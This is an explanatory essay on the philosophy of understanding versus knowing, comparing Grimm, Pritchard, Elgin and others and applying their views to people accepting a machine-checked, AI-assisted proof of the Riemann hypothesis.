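# Knowing That and Understanding Why When People Accept the Conclusions of Superhuman AI

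## What is the difference between knowing that something is true and understanding why?

A person can know that something is true without understanding why. Someone who understands why can explain it, and can usually say what would have happened if things had been a little different. Most people know that aspirin brings down a fever, or that a bridge will hold a lorry, but rely on others to understand why. The difference matters more now that AI systems reach correct conclusions that people can confirm but cannot follow.

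Plato and Aristotle prized *episteme*, which translators usually render as "knowledge", though several scholars think "understanding" fits better. Modern epistemologists worked mostly on knowledge of single facts, such as whether a person knows that she has two hands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), philosophers returned to understanding at the end of the twentieth century, when Catherine Elgin, Linda Zagzebski and Jonathan Kvanvig argued, on different grounds, that a theory of knowledge alone leaves out something people value.

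### Knowledge, justified belief and testimony

On the traditional analysis, a person knows something when it is true, she believes it, and her belief is justified, meaning she holds it on good grounds. Most philosophers add that the belief must not be true merely by luck. Knowledge in this sense can be easy to get. A person can know that it is raining just by looking, without knowing what rain consists of or when it will stop.

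A justified belief can be false. A traveller who reads on the station timetable that her train leaves at 9.14 has good grounds for believing it, even on a morning when the railway has cancelled the train without telling anyone. Her belief that morning is justified, but it is not knowledge because it is false.

Her belief also rests on testimony, which here means coming to believe something because a person says it or because an instrument or system shows it. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Stephen Grimm describes someone who can't be bothered to add 207 and 86 and takes a friend's word, or a calculator's display, that the answer is 293. Grimm counts this as testimonial knowledge in both cases, but the person doesn't see why the sum could not have been different. If the friend adds that the sum is *necessarily* 293, the listener can take that on trust too and still not see why.

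### The house fire

The standard example comes from Duncan Pritchard, and some versions of it depend on luck. In the basic version, as Grimm retells it, a family comes home to find that their house has burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and he believes the chief's answer that faulty wiring caused the fire.

*Knowing that* means knowing that a statement is true, whether or not one can say why it is true. A boy who sees a burned-down house knows that it burned down, even if he doesn't know what caused the fire.

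The boy also knows why the house burned down. *Knowing why* means knowing a true statement of the form "p because q", and he knows that the house burned down because the wiring was faulty. He learned this from a reliable source, in words he can follow, and he could pass it on to his friends. He knows why even though he has only the chief's word for it.

Yet he has, in Pritchard's words, "no conception of how faulty wiring might cause a fire". Nobody has explained to him that a damaged cable can overheat, or that heat inside a wall can set the timber alight. So, unlike the fire chief, he lacks *understanding why*, which means grasping how q makes p true, well enough to explain it and to say what would follow if q were different.

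Most philosophers think that understanding why, like knowledge, requires the truth. In Pritchard's example, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, a woman blames an arsonist for a house fire that the wiring caused. She does not understand why her house burned down, however well the arson story fits her other beliefs. People can also feel that they understand something when they don't. Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, imagines a shaman in a coffee shop who sees a cup tip over and thinks he willed it to. People have always humoured him, so he has some reason to believe in his powers, and he can even say what would have happened had he not willed it. But he is wrong, because the cup tipped over when a customer's knee knocked the table.

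Grimm, however, thinks the boy has some understanding of the fire if he sees from what the chief told him that the house would still be standing had the wiring been sound. The chief just understands it better. Grimm compares this to his own experience of chopping onions. He thinks he understands why his eyes water, because he knows that the onions cause it, not the time of day or the colour of his shirt. A chemist could also name the sulphur compounds responsible and predict which other vegetables would have the same effect. But if understanding required the chemist's knowledge, one could argue that it also requires basic physics, and then hardly anybody would understand anything.

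That seems a good argument against requiring someone to know the whole mechanism before we grant them any understanding. It is a weaker reply to the case of a boy who can only repeat the sentence. Grimm doubts that such a boy even believes the sentence. Perhaps the boy believes only that whatever the fire chief just said is true, which is a belief about the chief and not about wiring. Either way, understanding comes in degrees, and a person can have a correct explanation from a reliable source and still understand very little.

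### What a person who understands can do

Philosophers describe understanding why as *grasping* how things depend on one another. Grimm tries to explain this metaphor by comparing two ways a hand can grasp something. It can take hold of a baseball, or it can work a system of levers, moving one to see what the others do. He suggests that mental grasping resembles working the levers, because it is an ability to anticipate how a change in one part would change another, or leave it alone. Someone who saw a knee hit the coffee table and spill the coffee can say that a harder knock would also have spilled it, and that without any knock the cup would have stayed upright. Someone who was only told afterwards that the coffee spilled because of the knock might be unable to say either. Grimm says "might" because most people who are told this work out the rest at once, but doing so takes a step beyond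 accepting what they were told.

Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, has turned the metaphor into a list of abilities. She writes about moral understanding, but the form of her list doesn't limit it to morals. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) says that to understand why p, a person must judge that p and that q is the reason why p. In the house example, p is that the house burned down and q is that the wiring was faulty. In the right circumstances, the person must also be able to do the following successfully.

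- Follow an explanation of why p that someone else gives. She keeps up when the chief talks about current and heat.
- Put the reason why p into words of her own.
- Infer p, or at least that p is likely, once she learns that q. Had she seen the state of the wiring last week, she would have expected a fire.
- Draw the matching conclusion in a similar but not identical case. She hears of a caravan with a heater on a frayed lead, and she worries about the caravan.
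- Give the right explanation, q, when she has only the information that p.
- Give the right explanation in the similar case. The caravan has burned, and she thinks to ask about the lead.

Someone could coach the boy through part of this. Asked why the house burned down, he can say "faulty wiring", just as a student can reproduce memorized textbook facts in an exam. But he fails when asked about the caravan. Hills also distinguishes knowing why from understanding why on the grounds that someone can know why p and still be unable to handle a similar case. Her example, which Grimm also discusses, is a person who accepts on authority that eating meat is wrong because of what animals suffer under modern farming. Asked about fish, or about animals reared in better conditions, this person may have no answer.

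Croce (2019), in *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity*, observes that understanding comes in degrees because people have these abilities to a greater or lesser extent. Understanding is also hard to pass on because it depends on these abilities. Hills compares it to knowing how to do something. Nobody learns to swim from a description, and on her view people usually can't gain understanding just by being told the reason, but have to practise.

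Paulina Sliwa disagrees. On her account, which Croce contrasts with Hills's, understanding why something is true is just knowing enough about why it is true. Someone who understands knows more about which explanations are correct, which are not, and what rules them out, and an informant could in principle supply all of that piece by piece. Croce responds with the example of a patient whose doctor explains why acid reflux can make asthma worse. The patient then knows why it does, but may still have no idea how digestion and breathing affect each other. Sliwa could reply that the patient hasn't been told enough yet, and it isn't obvious how to settle the matter. Croce's own view falls between Sliwa's and Hills's, since he thinks that understanding requires grasping but that testimony can still convey understanding.

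Hills's list can serve as a test of whether a person understands, however this quarrel over the abilities is resolved. Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding*, reports considerable agreement that understanding why includes abilities such as constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions. She denies only that these abilities amount to practical know-how, and argues that ordinary knowledge that something is so involves abilities of the same kind.

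### Understanding a whole subject

People also say they understand the New York subway, a disease, or number theory. Philosophers call understanding a whole subject, rather than a single fact, *objectual understanding*. Grimm asks what someone might mean by saying that Paul knows a lot about the subway but doesn't really know it. Paul may know its history and all its routes by heart but lack a sense of how the parts work together, so he couldn't say, for instance, which other lines would fill up if one closed.

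Understanding a subject involves the same kind of grasp as understanding why, but on a larger scale. Grimm describes what a person grasps about the spilled coffee as a sort of "mini" structure whose parts are a knee, a table and a cup. Larger subjects leave more room for mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if understanding a subject required all of a person's beliefs about it to be true, a recognized expert would lose that understanding over one minor mistake, and nobody talks about experts that way.

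Understanding why something is true does not guarantee understanding the subject it belongs to, or vice versa. The cook with watering eyes understands why they water but may understand no chemistry. A mathematician can understand number theory as well as anyone alive and still have no idea why a particular theorem in it is true.

### Direct reasons and reasons for trust

One person works out the earlier sum by adding 7 and 6 to get 13, 200 and 80 to get 280, and then 13 and 280 to get 293. She has the *direct reasons*, the considerations that make the conclusion true. Another person reads 293 off the calculator. He believes it because calculators almost never get additions wrong and this one has worked for years. Those are *reasons for trust*, evidence that the source or method behind a conclusion is reliable.

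Someone who trusts a calculator may well have stronger reasons for his answer than someone who adds by hand, since people make mistakes when they carry a digit. But the calculator's record of accuracy doesn't explain why 207 and 86 make 293, which would be true even if its battery were dead. Reasons for trust can therefore fully justify a belief and still leave the person unable to explain why it is true.

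The distinction applies to decisions as well. Hills discusses a doctor who prescribes a medicine based on evidence about how well it works, and a patient who takes it because the doctor advised it. Julia Markovits, whose view Hills is examining, argues that the doctor's advice gives the patient a good reason to take the medicine. He is probably safer relying on her judgement than on his own reading. But if he develops an odd symptom, he doesn't know enough about the drug to decide whether to stop taking it, and has to ask her.

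Real cases are more mixed than this. The doctor did not run the drug trials herself, so she too relies partly on other people's word. Still, the chief knows about wiring and the doctor knows about the drug, so in these everyday examples someone we can ask has the direct reasons, or a good share of them. Perhaps nobody had such reasons for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026. The hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. The proof was made with AI and released as 17 million lines of machine-checked code that no person had read through.

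Anyone who accepts a conclusion on such terms, and then acts on it, faces two questions. The first is whether responsible reliance requires understanding or only a justified belief. Relying responsibly on a source means acting on its conclusion in a way that a careful person could defend, given the stakes and the evidence. The second is whether a person can answer for what she did if the only reasons she can give are reasons for trusting the source. This is a question about accountability, which means being the one who must answer for an act and bear any blame, sanction or duty of repair that follows.

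## What do Grimm, Pritchard and Elgin say understanding consists of?

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that the boy who can only repeat "faulty wiring" lacks something the fire chief has, but they disagree about what it is. Stephen Grimm thinks the boy lacks a kind of knowledge. Duncan Pritchard thinks he lacks an achievement of his own, because the chief did nearly all the thinking needed to find the cause. Catherine Elgin starts from whole subjects instead of single facts, and on her view the boy might understand something about fires even if some of his ideas about them were false. These views hardly differ over the boy, but they do differ over someone who hits on the right explanation by luck, or who learns about the world from a model that isn't strictly true.

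### Grimm on knowledge and grasping

Philosophers of science have mostly assumed that understanding is a kind of knowledge. Peter Lipton called it "simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes". Most epistemologists who wrote about understanding around the turn of the century disagreed, but Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, sided with the philosophers of science.

The epistemologist Linda Zagzebski had argued that people can know something without knowing that they know it, but can't understand something without being aware that they do. Grimm replies with the example of a woman who opens a refrigerator, finds it dark and warm, and then notices that it is unplugged. She thinks she understands why it stopped. But a short circuit stopped it, and somebody unplugged it afterwards for fear of a fire. She has the wrong cause, so she doesn't understand, and she couldn't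 discover this by reflection alone. Zagzebski could respond that the woman at least understands that refrigerators need electricity. But that is also a claim about how the world works, and people can be wrong about such claims too.

Even if understanding is knowledge, Grimm thinks it takes more than believing a true statement of the form "A because of B" on good grounds. He imagines a mechanic telling him that the gauges in his 1991 Volkswagen are dead because of a bad ignition switch. Like the boy, Grimm would have an excellent reason to believe this and still have no idea how a switch could do that.

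Grimm argues that accepting more statements isn't enough for understanding, because you can "pile up assents as high as you like without getting a grasping". Suppose a teacher tells a pupil that the key to a proof is that one element is divisible by another. The pupil could accept this and every further explanation on trust without ever seeing how the theorem depends on the divisibility.

Grimm (2015), in *Understanding and Transparency*, describes what a person grasps as a map. In the example of the spilled coffee, the map has points for the position of the knee, the time of day, the music in the shop, the colour of the cup and the spill, and only the knee has an arrow leading to the spill. Someone could accept this map on an expert's word and learn it by heart, but still lack the kind of grasp that Grimm compares to working a set of levers. Each point stands for something that could have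 been otherwise, and a person understands only if she can change one of them in her mind and say what would happen to the rest.

On this view, understanding the US House of Representatives takes the same ability as understanding a spill, applied to a much bigger map that includes bills, amendments and committees. Grimm therefore thinks objectual understanding and understanding why don't differ in kind. How much of the map a person must get right may depend on the setting. He guesses that getting 40 per cent right could be enough at a cocktail party but not in an exam.

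Grimm defends the view that understanding is a kind of knowledge against the objection that knowing seems to require only accepting a truth on good grounds. He replies that some knowledge already requires more. A child who accepts on a teacher's authority that 2 + 2 = 4 knows it, but doesn't know it *a priori*, which would require seeing for herself that it could not be otherwise. Nobody thinks this extra "seeing" stops a priori knowledge from being knowledge, so the grasping involved in understanding shouldn't stop it from being knowledge either. This is a good reply, but it makes the dispute partly verbal, because Alison Hills, who thinks understanding is a set of abilities, could accept nearly everything Grimm says about grasping and object only to his calling the result knowledge.

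### Pritchard on achievement and luck

Carter and Gordon report in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem* that, for Pritchard, understanding why always involves a "strong cognitive achievement", which roughly means getting something right through one's own intellectual ability when doing so took real skill or effort. He bases his view that understanding is worth more than knowledge on this idea. It also explains how the boy can know why the house burned down without having achieved much.

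*Epistemic luck*, where a belief is true partly by accident, also affects knowledge and achievement differently. For example, a man might look at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier and correctly believe that it is two o'clock. He has good grounds for his belief, but most philosophers deny that he knows the time. Philosophers often call these Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, whose short 1963 paper made them famous.

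Pritchard distinguishes two kinds of luck. In the first, an accident comes between the belief and the fact. A walker mistakes a shaggy dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. She is right, but only because a real sheep is hidden from view. In the second, nothing comes between the belief and the fact, but the surroundings could easily have misled the person. A driver looks at a real barn and believes it is a barn, unaware that nearly everything else in the district that looks like a barn is a painted front.

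The house fire example has two versions, one for each kind of luck. In both, an adult who knows roughly what electricity can do comes home to a burning house and asks someone in a fire officer's uniform what caused the fire. The person correctly answers that it was faulty wiring.

In one version, the person in uniform is on the way to a fancy-dress party and made the answer up. Pritchard says the homeowner neither knows nor understands why the house is burning. The explanation is correct only by coincidence, so the homeowner's ability is not why he has the right one, however sensibly he thinks about what he heard.

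In the other version, the officer is real and has found the cause, but most of the other people in uniform are impostors. *Reassessing lucky understanding* (2022) describes a case like this, in which a man called Nero happens to ask one of the few real firefighters on the scene. Pritchard thinks that Nero doesn't know why his house is on fire, because he could easily have asked an impostor, but that he does understand why. Nero heard a correct explanation from someone who had investigated, and he used his own grasp of electricity to make sense of it. Making sense of it is still his own doing despite the impostors nearby, just as an archer's bullseye is still hers if a gust of wind could have spoiled it but didn't.

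If Pritchard is right that the boy knows why without understanding and that Nero understands without knowing, then understanding can't be a kind of knowledge. Pritchard still agrees with Grimm that understanding is *factive*, meaning that it requires truth. The abstract of Pritchard's chapter *Understanding* describes the central kind of understanding as both factive and incompatible with Gettier-style luck.

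### Kvanvig's lucky reader

Jonathan Kvanvig went further than Pritchard. In a 2003 book, he imagined someone who reads a history of the Comanche and comes to see why they dominated the southern plains of North America. Everything in the history is true, but most of the other books she might have picked up are full of errors. Kvanvig says that she doesn't know these things, because she was lucky, but that she does understand them. He argued that once a person's beliefs are true, her understanding depends on how she connects them, not on where she got them.

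Grimm points out that this story conflates two kinds of luck. A reader may have a bad book that happens to be right, or a good book in a library of bad ones. The three philosophers judge these situations differently.

| The reader's situation | Kvanvig in 2003 | Pritchard | Grimm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reliable book among reliable books | Knowledge and understanding | Knowledge and understanding | Knowledge and understanding |
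| A reliable book among unreliable ones | Understanding only | Understanding only | Both or neither, depending on the details |
| An unreliable book that happens to be right | Understanding only | Neither | Neither |

Kvanvig's verdict is hardest to accept when the book is bad. Suppose its author claims, in an explanation Grimm invented for the example, that the Comanche won their battles because barter economies produce cunning people, and bases this on a single sample. Even if the claim is true, the author doesn't understand why the Comanche were dominant, and it's hard to see how readers could get from him an understanding he lacks. A book that only lists facts and leaves readers to work out the explanation is no better if its author invented the facts. In Grimm's most extreme example, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of an accurate history. Its readers might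 understand the logic of the story, or some possible tribe, but they wouldn't understand the actual Comanche.

The case of a good book among bad ones is less clear, and Grimm argues that luck often leaves knowledge intact here too. In an example he borrows from John Hawthorne, six children each take a book at random and look up the capital of Austria, but only one of the books has it right. People say that the child whose book gave Vienna knows the capital, even though that child got the right book by luck. They are less willing to say this if the books' authors consulted a Ouija board. And if a reader has already believed everything in twenty books of lies about dinosaurs and space travel, it seems doubtful that she either knows or understands what she reads about the Comanche in the one accurate book.

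Grimm reports that in 2009 Kvanvig conceded he might need a "minor revision", a requirement that the person's grasp come from a reliable source. Grimm doesn't think the change is minor, since it would make understanding depend on something outside the person's head, which Kvanvig had set out to deny.

Pritchard's position is harder to refute, but Grimm also has an example against it that involves luck in the surroundings. Becky watches a blacksmith bring a hammer down on a chestnut, which shatters. She correctly concludes that the blow shattered it. But the blacksmith normally heats the anvil until the chestnuts burst by themselves, and times his hammer to touch each one as it bursts. This time he forgot to heat the anvil. On any other day, Becky would have drawn the same conclusion and been wrong. Grimm concludes that she doesn't really understand why the chestnut shattered.

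Hannon's *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding* describes experiments, published in 2018, in which Daniel Wilkenfeld, Dillon Plunkett and Tania Lombrozo tested this example on the public. Each participant read one of four stories about Becky, then rated either her knowledge or her understanding. Her belief was true in the normal way, false, true because of the blacksmith's slip, or true because a drug made her hallucinate exactly what was happening. The researchers found no significant difference between the two ratings in any story. In a separate study by Colaço and colleagues, most people were also willing to say that the driver among the painted fronts knows that he is looking at a barn.

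These results support Grimm's claim that knowledge and understanding go together, and they count against Pritchard's use of Nero. But luck had only a small effect on participants' judgements of either, so the public seems readier than Grimm to credit Becky with understanding. Ordinary usage can't settle what understanding is, but apparently not everyone finds the verdicts about lucky cases obvious, as the argument from those cases requires.

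### Does understanding reduce to knowledge?

Paulina Sliwa and Christoph Kelp both hold that to understand something is just to know enough about it. Ross (2020), in *Is Understanding Reducible?*, explains that they can't simply equate understanding why with knowing why, because then the boy and an electrician who had investigated the fire would understand it equally well. So Sliwa and Kelp also count what else a person knows about the matter, such as how wires fail and why houses burn. Kelp adds that this knowledge must be well connected, because someone who can't connect what they know will understand less.

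Sliwa compares this to the view that mental states depend entirely on the brain. People who hold that view must accept that a mind can't change unless something in a brain changes. Likewise, if understanding is nothing but knowledge, nobody's understanding can improve unless she gains some knowledge or better connects what she already knows. Ross tests this consequence with three people.

Annie, Brian and Carl start out knowing the same things. They know that methane heats the planet, that the petroleum industry produces it, and that it's wrong to support industries that damage the environment. None of them has heard that the meat industry produces methane. Annie sees a headline saying so in the *New York Times*, which she knows is reliable. Brian sees a similar headline on a conspiracy website, next to articles about faked Moon landings. Carl reads nothing. Annie and Brian believe what they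 read and decide that supporting the meat industry is wrong, for the same reason that supporting the petroleum industry is.

Brian doesn't know that the meat industry produces methane, because his source is very unreliable. Yet he now seems to understand why eating meat is wrong better than Carl does, and just as well as Annie. (The example assumes that it is wrong.) He would give the same explanation as Annie and draw the same conclusions from it. If he does understand it better, then a true belief that isn't knowledge has improved his understanding, and Sliwa and Kelp are mistaken.

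They could reply that what improved Brian's understanding was something he does know. But it can't be the conditional that if the meat industry produces methane then it harms the environment, because Carl knew that too. And it isn't obvious that Brian knows the conclusion he drew. A detective who believes for no good reason that the butler's fingerprints are on the knife doesn't thereby know that the butler did it, even if it's true.

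But anyone who agrees with Grimm about bad sources can deny that Brian understands in the first place. Brian is in the same position as the reader of an unreliable book that happens to be right, and Grimm denies that such a reader understands. Brian might just have a correct story that he got by accident. So the example will mostly persuade people who already think that someone can gain understanding from a bad source. Ross has a more general argument that seems harder to answer. A historian who understands why the Roman Empire fell relies on a vast number of beliefs and assumptions from many different sources. Probably not all of those that contribute to her understanding count as knowledge, and it seems harsh to say that the ones that don't count add nothing.

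Other philosophers have looked for cases where someone understands something but lacks one of the requirements for knowledge. Hills describes a student who has correctly worked out, from details in a history book, why Napoleon was a great general. A teacher he considers extremely trustworthy then tells him that Napoleon was not a great general. The teacher is merely prejudiced, but the student doesn't know this and ignores him anyway. Hills says the student still understands why Napoleon was a great general but no longer knows why, because he ignored what looked like good evidence. Hannon doesn't share this intuition. He notes that, as Hills admits, it sounds wrong to tell someone "you understand why, but you don't know why".

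Finnur Dellsén describes a schoolgirl, Alice, who has failed every assignment this year but then proves Pythagoras' theorem without help, using a version of the original proof. The proof feels no different to her from her earlier attempts, so she has good reason to think she has failed again. Alice has the direct reasons for the theorem but no reasons to trust herself as the person who found them. Dellsén thinks she understands the theorem without having a justified belief in it. Hannon replies that her grasp of how the theorem follows justifies her belief. Her bad record should make her doubt whether she has grasped this, but she still has.

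In Wilkenfeld's example, belief is missing instead. Richard, a skilled investigator, has worked out in detail how the failure of a rubber seal would have made the space shuttle *Challenger* explode. That is what happened, but a cover-up has left him only about 30 per cent confident of it. Hannon thinks Richard doesn't understand why the shuttle exploded, because if someone asked him, he would either say that he didn't understand it or give the wrong cause. It seems fairer to say that Richard understands very well how the failure of such a seal could destroy a shuttle, but isn't sure whether that is what destroyed *Challenger*.

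None of these cases refutes Sliwa and Kelp's view, but together they make it harder to defend, because anyone who holds it has to say that people like Alice and the historian either know more or understand less than they seem to.

### Elgin on false models

Elgin is mainly interested in what it is to understand a subject, usually a scientific one. In *Models in Scientific Understanding*, she says that someone who understands a topic holds a connected network of commitments about it that they can endorse on reflection. The commitments must be in "reflective equilibrium", meaning that the person has adjusted them to one another until they fit together. The network must also be "grounded in fact", respond properly to evidence, and let the person draw nontrivial conclusions about the topic, and perhaps act on them.

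Elgin's account is holistic, because a statement contributes to understanding through its place in a network of commitments. It is also non-factive, because some of those commitments may be false. Elgin (2023) argues in *An Anatomy of Understanding* that science gives us understanding of its subjects through models that idealize and distort them, so an understanding of a subject can't consist only of true beliefs.

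Her best-known example is the ideal gas. Physics students learn the equation *pV = nRT*, in which *p* is the pressure of a gas, *V* its volume, *n* the amount of it, *T* its temperature and *R* a constant. They can use it to work out that halving the volume at the same temperature will double the pressure. In the model behind the equation, the molecules are perfectly elastic spheres that take up practically no room and don't attract one another. No such gas exists, but at ordinary pressures real gases behave very much as the equation predicts, and a student who has mastered the model can answer many of Grimm's what-if questions.

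Elgin calls such models *felicitous falsehoods*. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), she argues that a false model can help people see something that a fully accurate description would hide. She therefore thinks it is too modest to call these models harmless, as other philosophers often do. Michael Strevens, for example, argues that idealizations are acceptable when the details they get wrong make no difference to what scientists want to explain.

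Elgin discusses a model of water dripping from a tap. The full equations for the changing shape and speed of a drop are too hard to solve, so physicists treat the water, just before a drop breaks off, as a vertical line with no width, and ignore gravity. These simplifications show why different liquids have the same shape at the breaking point. Elgin argues that knowing the exact truth about every drip from every tap wouldn't alone show someone that gravity doesn't matter at that point, or that all these drips follow one pattern, because the pattern only appears when people leave out the details.

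Biologists do something similar when they treat a population as infinitely large, although no population could be. In real populations, some genes become more or less common by chance. These chance effects would vanish in an infinite population, so imagining one lets biologists work out what the other influences would do without chance.

Elgin uses Angela Potochnik's account of the drops. Potochnik thinks science needs idealized models partly because human minds are limited. Elgin agrees that our minds are limited but denies that models merely compensate for this. She thinks models are more like a microscope, which lets people see what no human eye could see unaided, than like spectacles, which bring weak eyes up to the normal standard. "Even an omniscient God", Elgin writes, would do well to use models to understand how fluids or populations behave.

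### Must understanding be true?

Doyle, Egan and colleagues observe in *Non-Factive Understanding* that the ideal gas has become the main example in this dispute. Those who think that understanding requires truth can reply to Elgin that a physicist who uses the model doesn't believe that molecules take up no room. Grimm suggests that people accept such models with a qualification, namely that if the molecules were like this, the gas would behave in a certain way. That statement is true, and so is the statement that real gases behave in nearly the same way under ordinary conditions.

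Hannon distinguishes the route to understanding from what a person ends up understanding. A false model can be an excellent route, perhaps the only one people can manage, to understanding something true about gases. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* even recommends this as the best reading of Elgin. According to its abstract, the falsehoods are valuable as instruments but don't provide understanding in themselves. Ross, in *The truth about better understanding?*, also argues that a strictly factive theory can deal with Elgin's examples.

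This reply works well for the ideal gas. Elgin can insist that the physicist sees the pattern in the drops only through the idealization, but the pattern is still real, and the physicist's beliefs about it can be true. The reply is less convincing when people believe the falsehood itself. Hannon quotes two such examples from Elgin's earlier work. A second grader who thinks that humans descended from apes is wrong, since humans and apes share an ancestor that wasn't strictly an ape, but she understands more than a child who thinks humans and apes are unrelated. Copernicus wrongly thought that the Earth goes round the Sun in a circle, but his theory was still a major advance in understanding how the planets move.

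Kvanvig allows some false beliefs at the edges of a person's understanding, as long as the central ones are true. This doesn't fit Copernicus well, because the shape of an orbit is central to astronomy. A better answer for the factive side may be that Copernicus understood the motion of the planets only to the extent that he was right, and that his belief in circular orbits added nothing to that understanding. Elgin would probably reply that no one at the time could have separated the true part of the theory from the false part, and that Copernicus needed the whole theory to make any predictions.

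If understanding can include falsehoods, though, Elgin's account may count too much as understanding. An experienced astrologer has an elaborate network of ideas that fit together, that she endorses on reflection, and that let her draw many conclusions about people's love affairs and careers. Grimm's shaman, who thinks he spilled the coffee by willing it, also has a story that fits everything else he believes. Yet neither understands the events they claim to explain.

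Elgin's definition excludes both of them, because the network has to be grounded in fact and respond to evidence. In *Understanding and The Facts*, Elgin (2007) asks for "sufficient but not slavish sensitivity to the facts". She calls useful falsehoods felicitous, but a falsehood qualifies only if its inaccuracy gives people non-accidental access to a real feature of what they are studying. The ideal gas passes this test because real gases share the pattern it displays, whereas a horoscope fails because it reveals no real pattern in people's love lives.

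That rules out the astrologer, but it doesn't settle how much sensitivity is enough. Ptolemy's astronomy put the Earth at the centre of the universe, and for centuries it predicted the positions of the planets quite well. On Elgin's account, a medieval astronomer who had mastered it seems to have understood something about how the planets move, though less than Copernicus did. Grimm would more likely say that the astronomer understood Ptolemy's theory by knowing what it claimed, just as Hannon says people today can understand astrology without believing it. It isn't clear that Elgin's answer is worse. She has to accept that no sharp line separates a poor understanding of the world from none at all, but anyone who thinks that understanding comes in degrees must accept something similar.

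### A person who knows only that a checker accepted the result

Suppose that Ruth hears of a new mathematical result. She knows that a reliable checker, a program that goes through proofs step by step, has accepted it, and that the checker has an excellent record. She knows what the result states but nothing else about it, including how the proof goes, so her only reasons for believing it are reasons to trust the checker. Suppose too that these reasons are enough for her to know that the result is true, which some philosophers would dispute.

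None of the three would say that Ruth understands why the result is true. On Grimm's account she is worse off than the boy with the burned house, who could at least say "because of the wiring". Ruth can't give even a short true explanation like that, since the checker's acceptance doesn't make the result true. She may well understand why the checker's verdict deserves trust, and could say that the checker would have rejected the proof if it had contained a false step. That answers a what-if question about the checker, but she can't say whether the result would still hold without one of its assumptions.

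Giving her the proof to read wouldn't necessarily change that. She might agree with every line, as the pupil agreed with the teacher, and still not see what the result depends on. To understand it in Grimm's sense, she would have to be able to drop an assumption and see where the argument breaks down. His account can cover mathematics, where nothing causes a theorem to be true, because he speaks of "dependence" partly to include relations other than cause and effect.

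For Pritchard, understanding has to be the person's own achievement. Ruth deserves some credit for relying on a good checker, but she did nothing to find out why the result is true, so he would say that she knows it without understanding why it holds. If most of the checkers she might have used were faulty and she happened to pick a sound one, he would say that she doesn't know the result either. But if she had followed a good explanation and used her own mathematical ability to make sense of it, then on his view she could understand why the result holds, even if most of the other explanations within reach were wrong.

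On Sliwa's view, Ruth needs to know more about why the result is true. Philosophers separately dispute whether anyone could give her that knowledge just by telling her.

Ruth gains more understanding on Elgin's account than on the other two, provided she already knows the subject. A working mathematician who learns that the result is true can draw conclusions from it, give up projects that assumed it was false, and see connections between other theorems that she hadn't noticed. This improves her network of commitments and therefore, on Elgin's account, her understanding of the subject, even though she still has no idea why the result holds. Grimm could agree, since a person can understand a subject well without understanding one part of it. But a beginner who learns the same thing from the same checker has nothing to connect it to, so her understanding of mathematics hardly changes.

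Elgin would say that Ruth understands why the result holds only if she has a network of commitments about the reasons for it that she can use in her own inferences and arguments. A list of true statements about the proof wouldn't be enough if she could draw no conclusions from it. But Elgin wouldn't require all of Ruth's commitments to be strictly true. A simplified sketch of the proof, wrong in several details, could give her some understanding if its simplifications brought out the idea that makes the real proof work.

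## How can people confirm an AI's conclusion without grasping why it holds?

In November 2026, mathematicians were in much the same position as Ruth, who knows only that a reliable checker has accepted a result. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude, the company's model. The next day, the maintainers of the checking software declared the proof correct, although nobody had read it through.

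People can confirm an AI's conclusion by having machines check every step of the reasoning, by testing whether the conclusion holds in practice, or by relying on the track record of whoever produced it. All three methods can leave a person with no idea why the conclusion is true, but they fail in different ways.

### What the hypothesis states

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get bigger, but in no obvious pattern. The logarithmic integral is a standard formula for estimating how many primes there are below a given number. For one million it gives about 78,628, which is 130 more than the true count of 78,498. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for one million is 1,000.

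Bernhard Riemann put the hypothesis as a claim about the zeta function. Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, introduces this function as a sum that anyone can start by hand. Pick a number *s*, raise every whole number to the power *s*, and add up the reciprocals:

ζ(*s*) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

If *s* is 2, the sum settles on π²/6, or about 1.645. Leonhard Euler noticed that multiplying together one factor for each prime gives the same value:

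ζ(*s*) = 1/(1 − 1/2ˢ) × 1/(1 − 1/3ˢ) × 1/(1 − 1/5ˢ) × …

This works because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. It is also why the zeta function carries information about how the primes are distributed.

Riemann let *s* be a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part and can stand for a point on a plane. He extended the function to points where the original sum doesn't settle on any value. The function equals zero at some points. Mathematicians call the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on "trivial". All the others have a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that their real part is always 1/2, which would put them all on one vertical line.

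### Seventeen million lines and no paper

Somebody claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis every year, and nearly all of these proofs are wrong. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Maier (2026) points out that Alpöge's claim was different because it came from a serious number theorist and because there was no paper. Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a *proof assistant*, which is software that checks each step of a proof written as code. The code came in 175,187 files, or modules, of about a hundred lines each. Someone who read a line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about sixteen years to finish.

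*Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Alpöge said the proof took up more than 250,000 pages and that it would be inappropriate to post something so long and unreadable. Three days later, he admitted that the figure was a joke (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof was actually about 60,000 pages long, and Alpöge guessed that most of it would turn out to be unnecessary.

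People could follow an earlier result of Claude's. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had made progress on a related problem by raising the proven minimum share of nontrivial zeros on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Two of the company's mathematicians studied Claude's paper, confirmed that it was right, and wrote a short version of the proof for experts.

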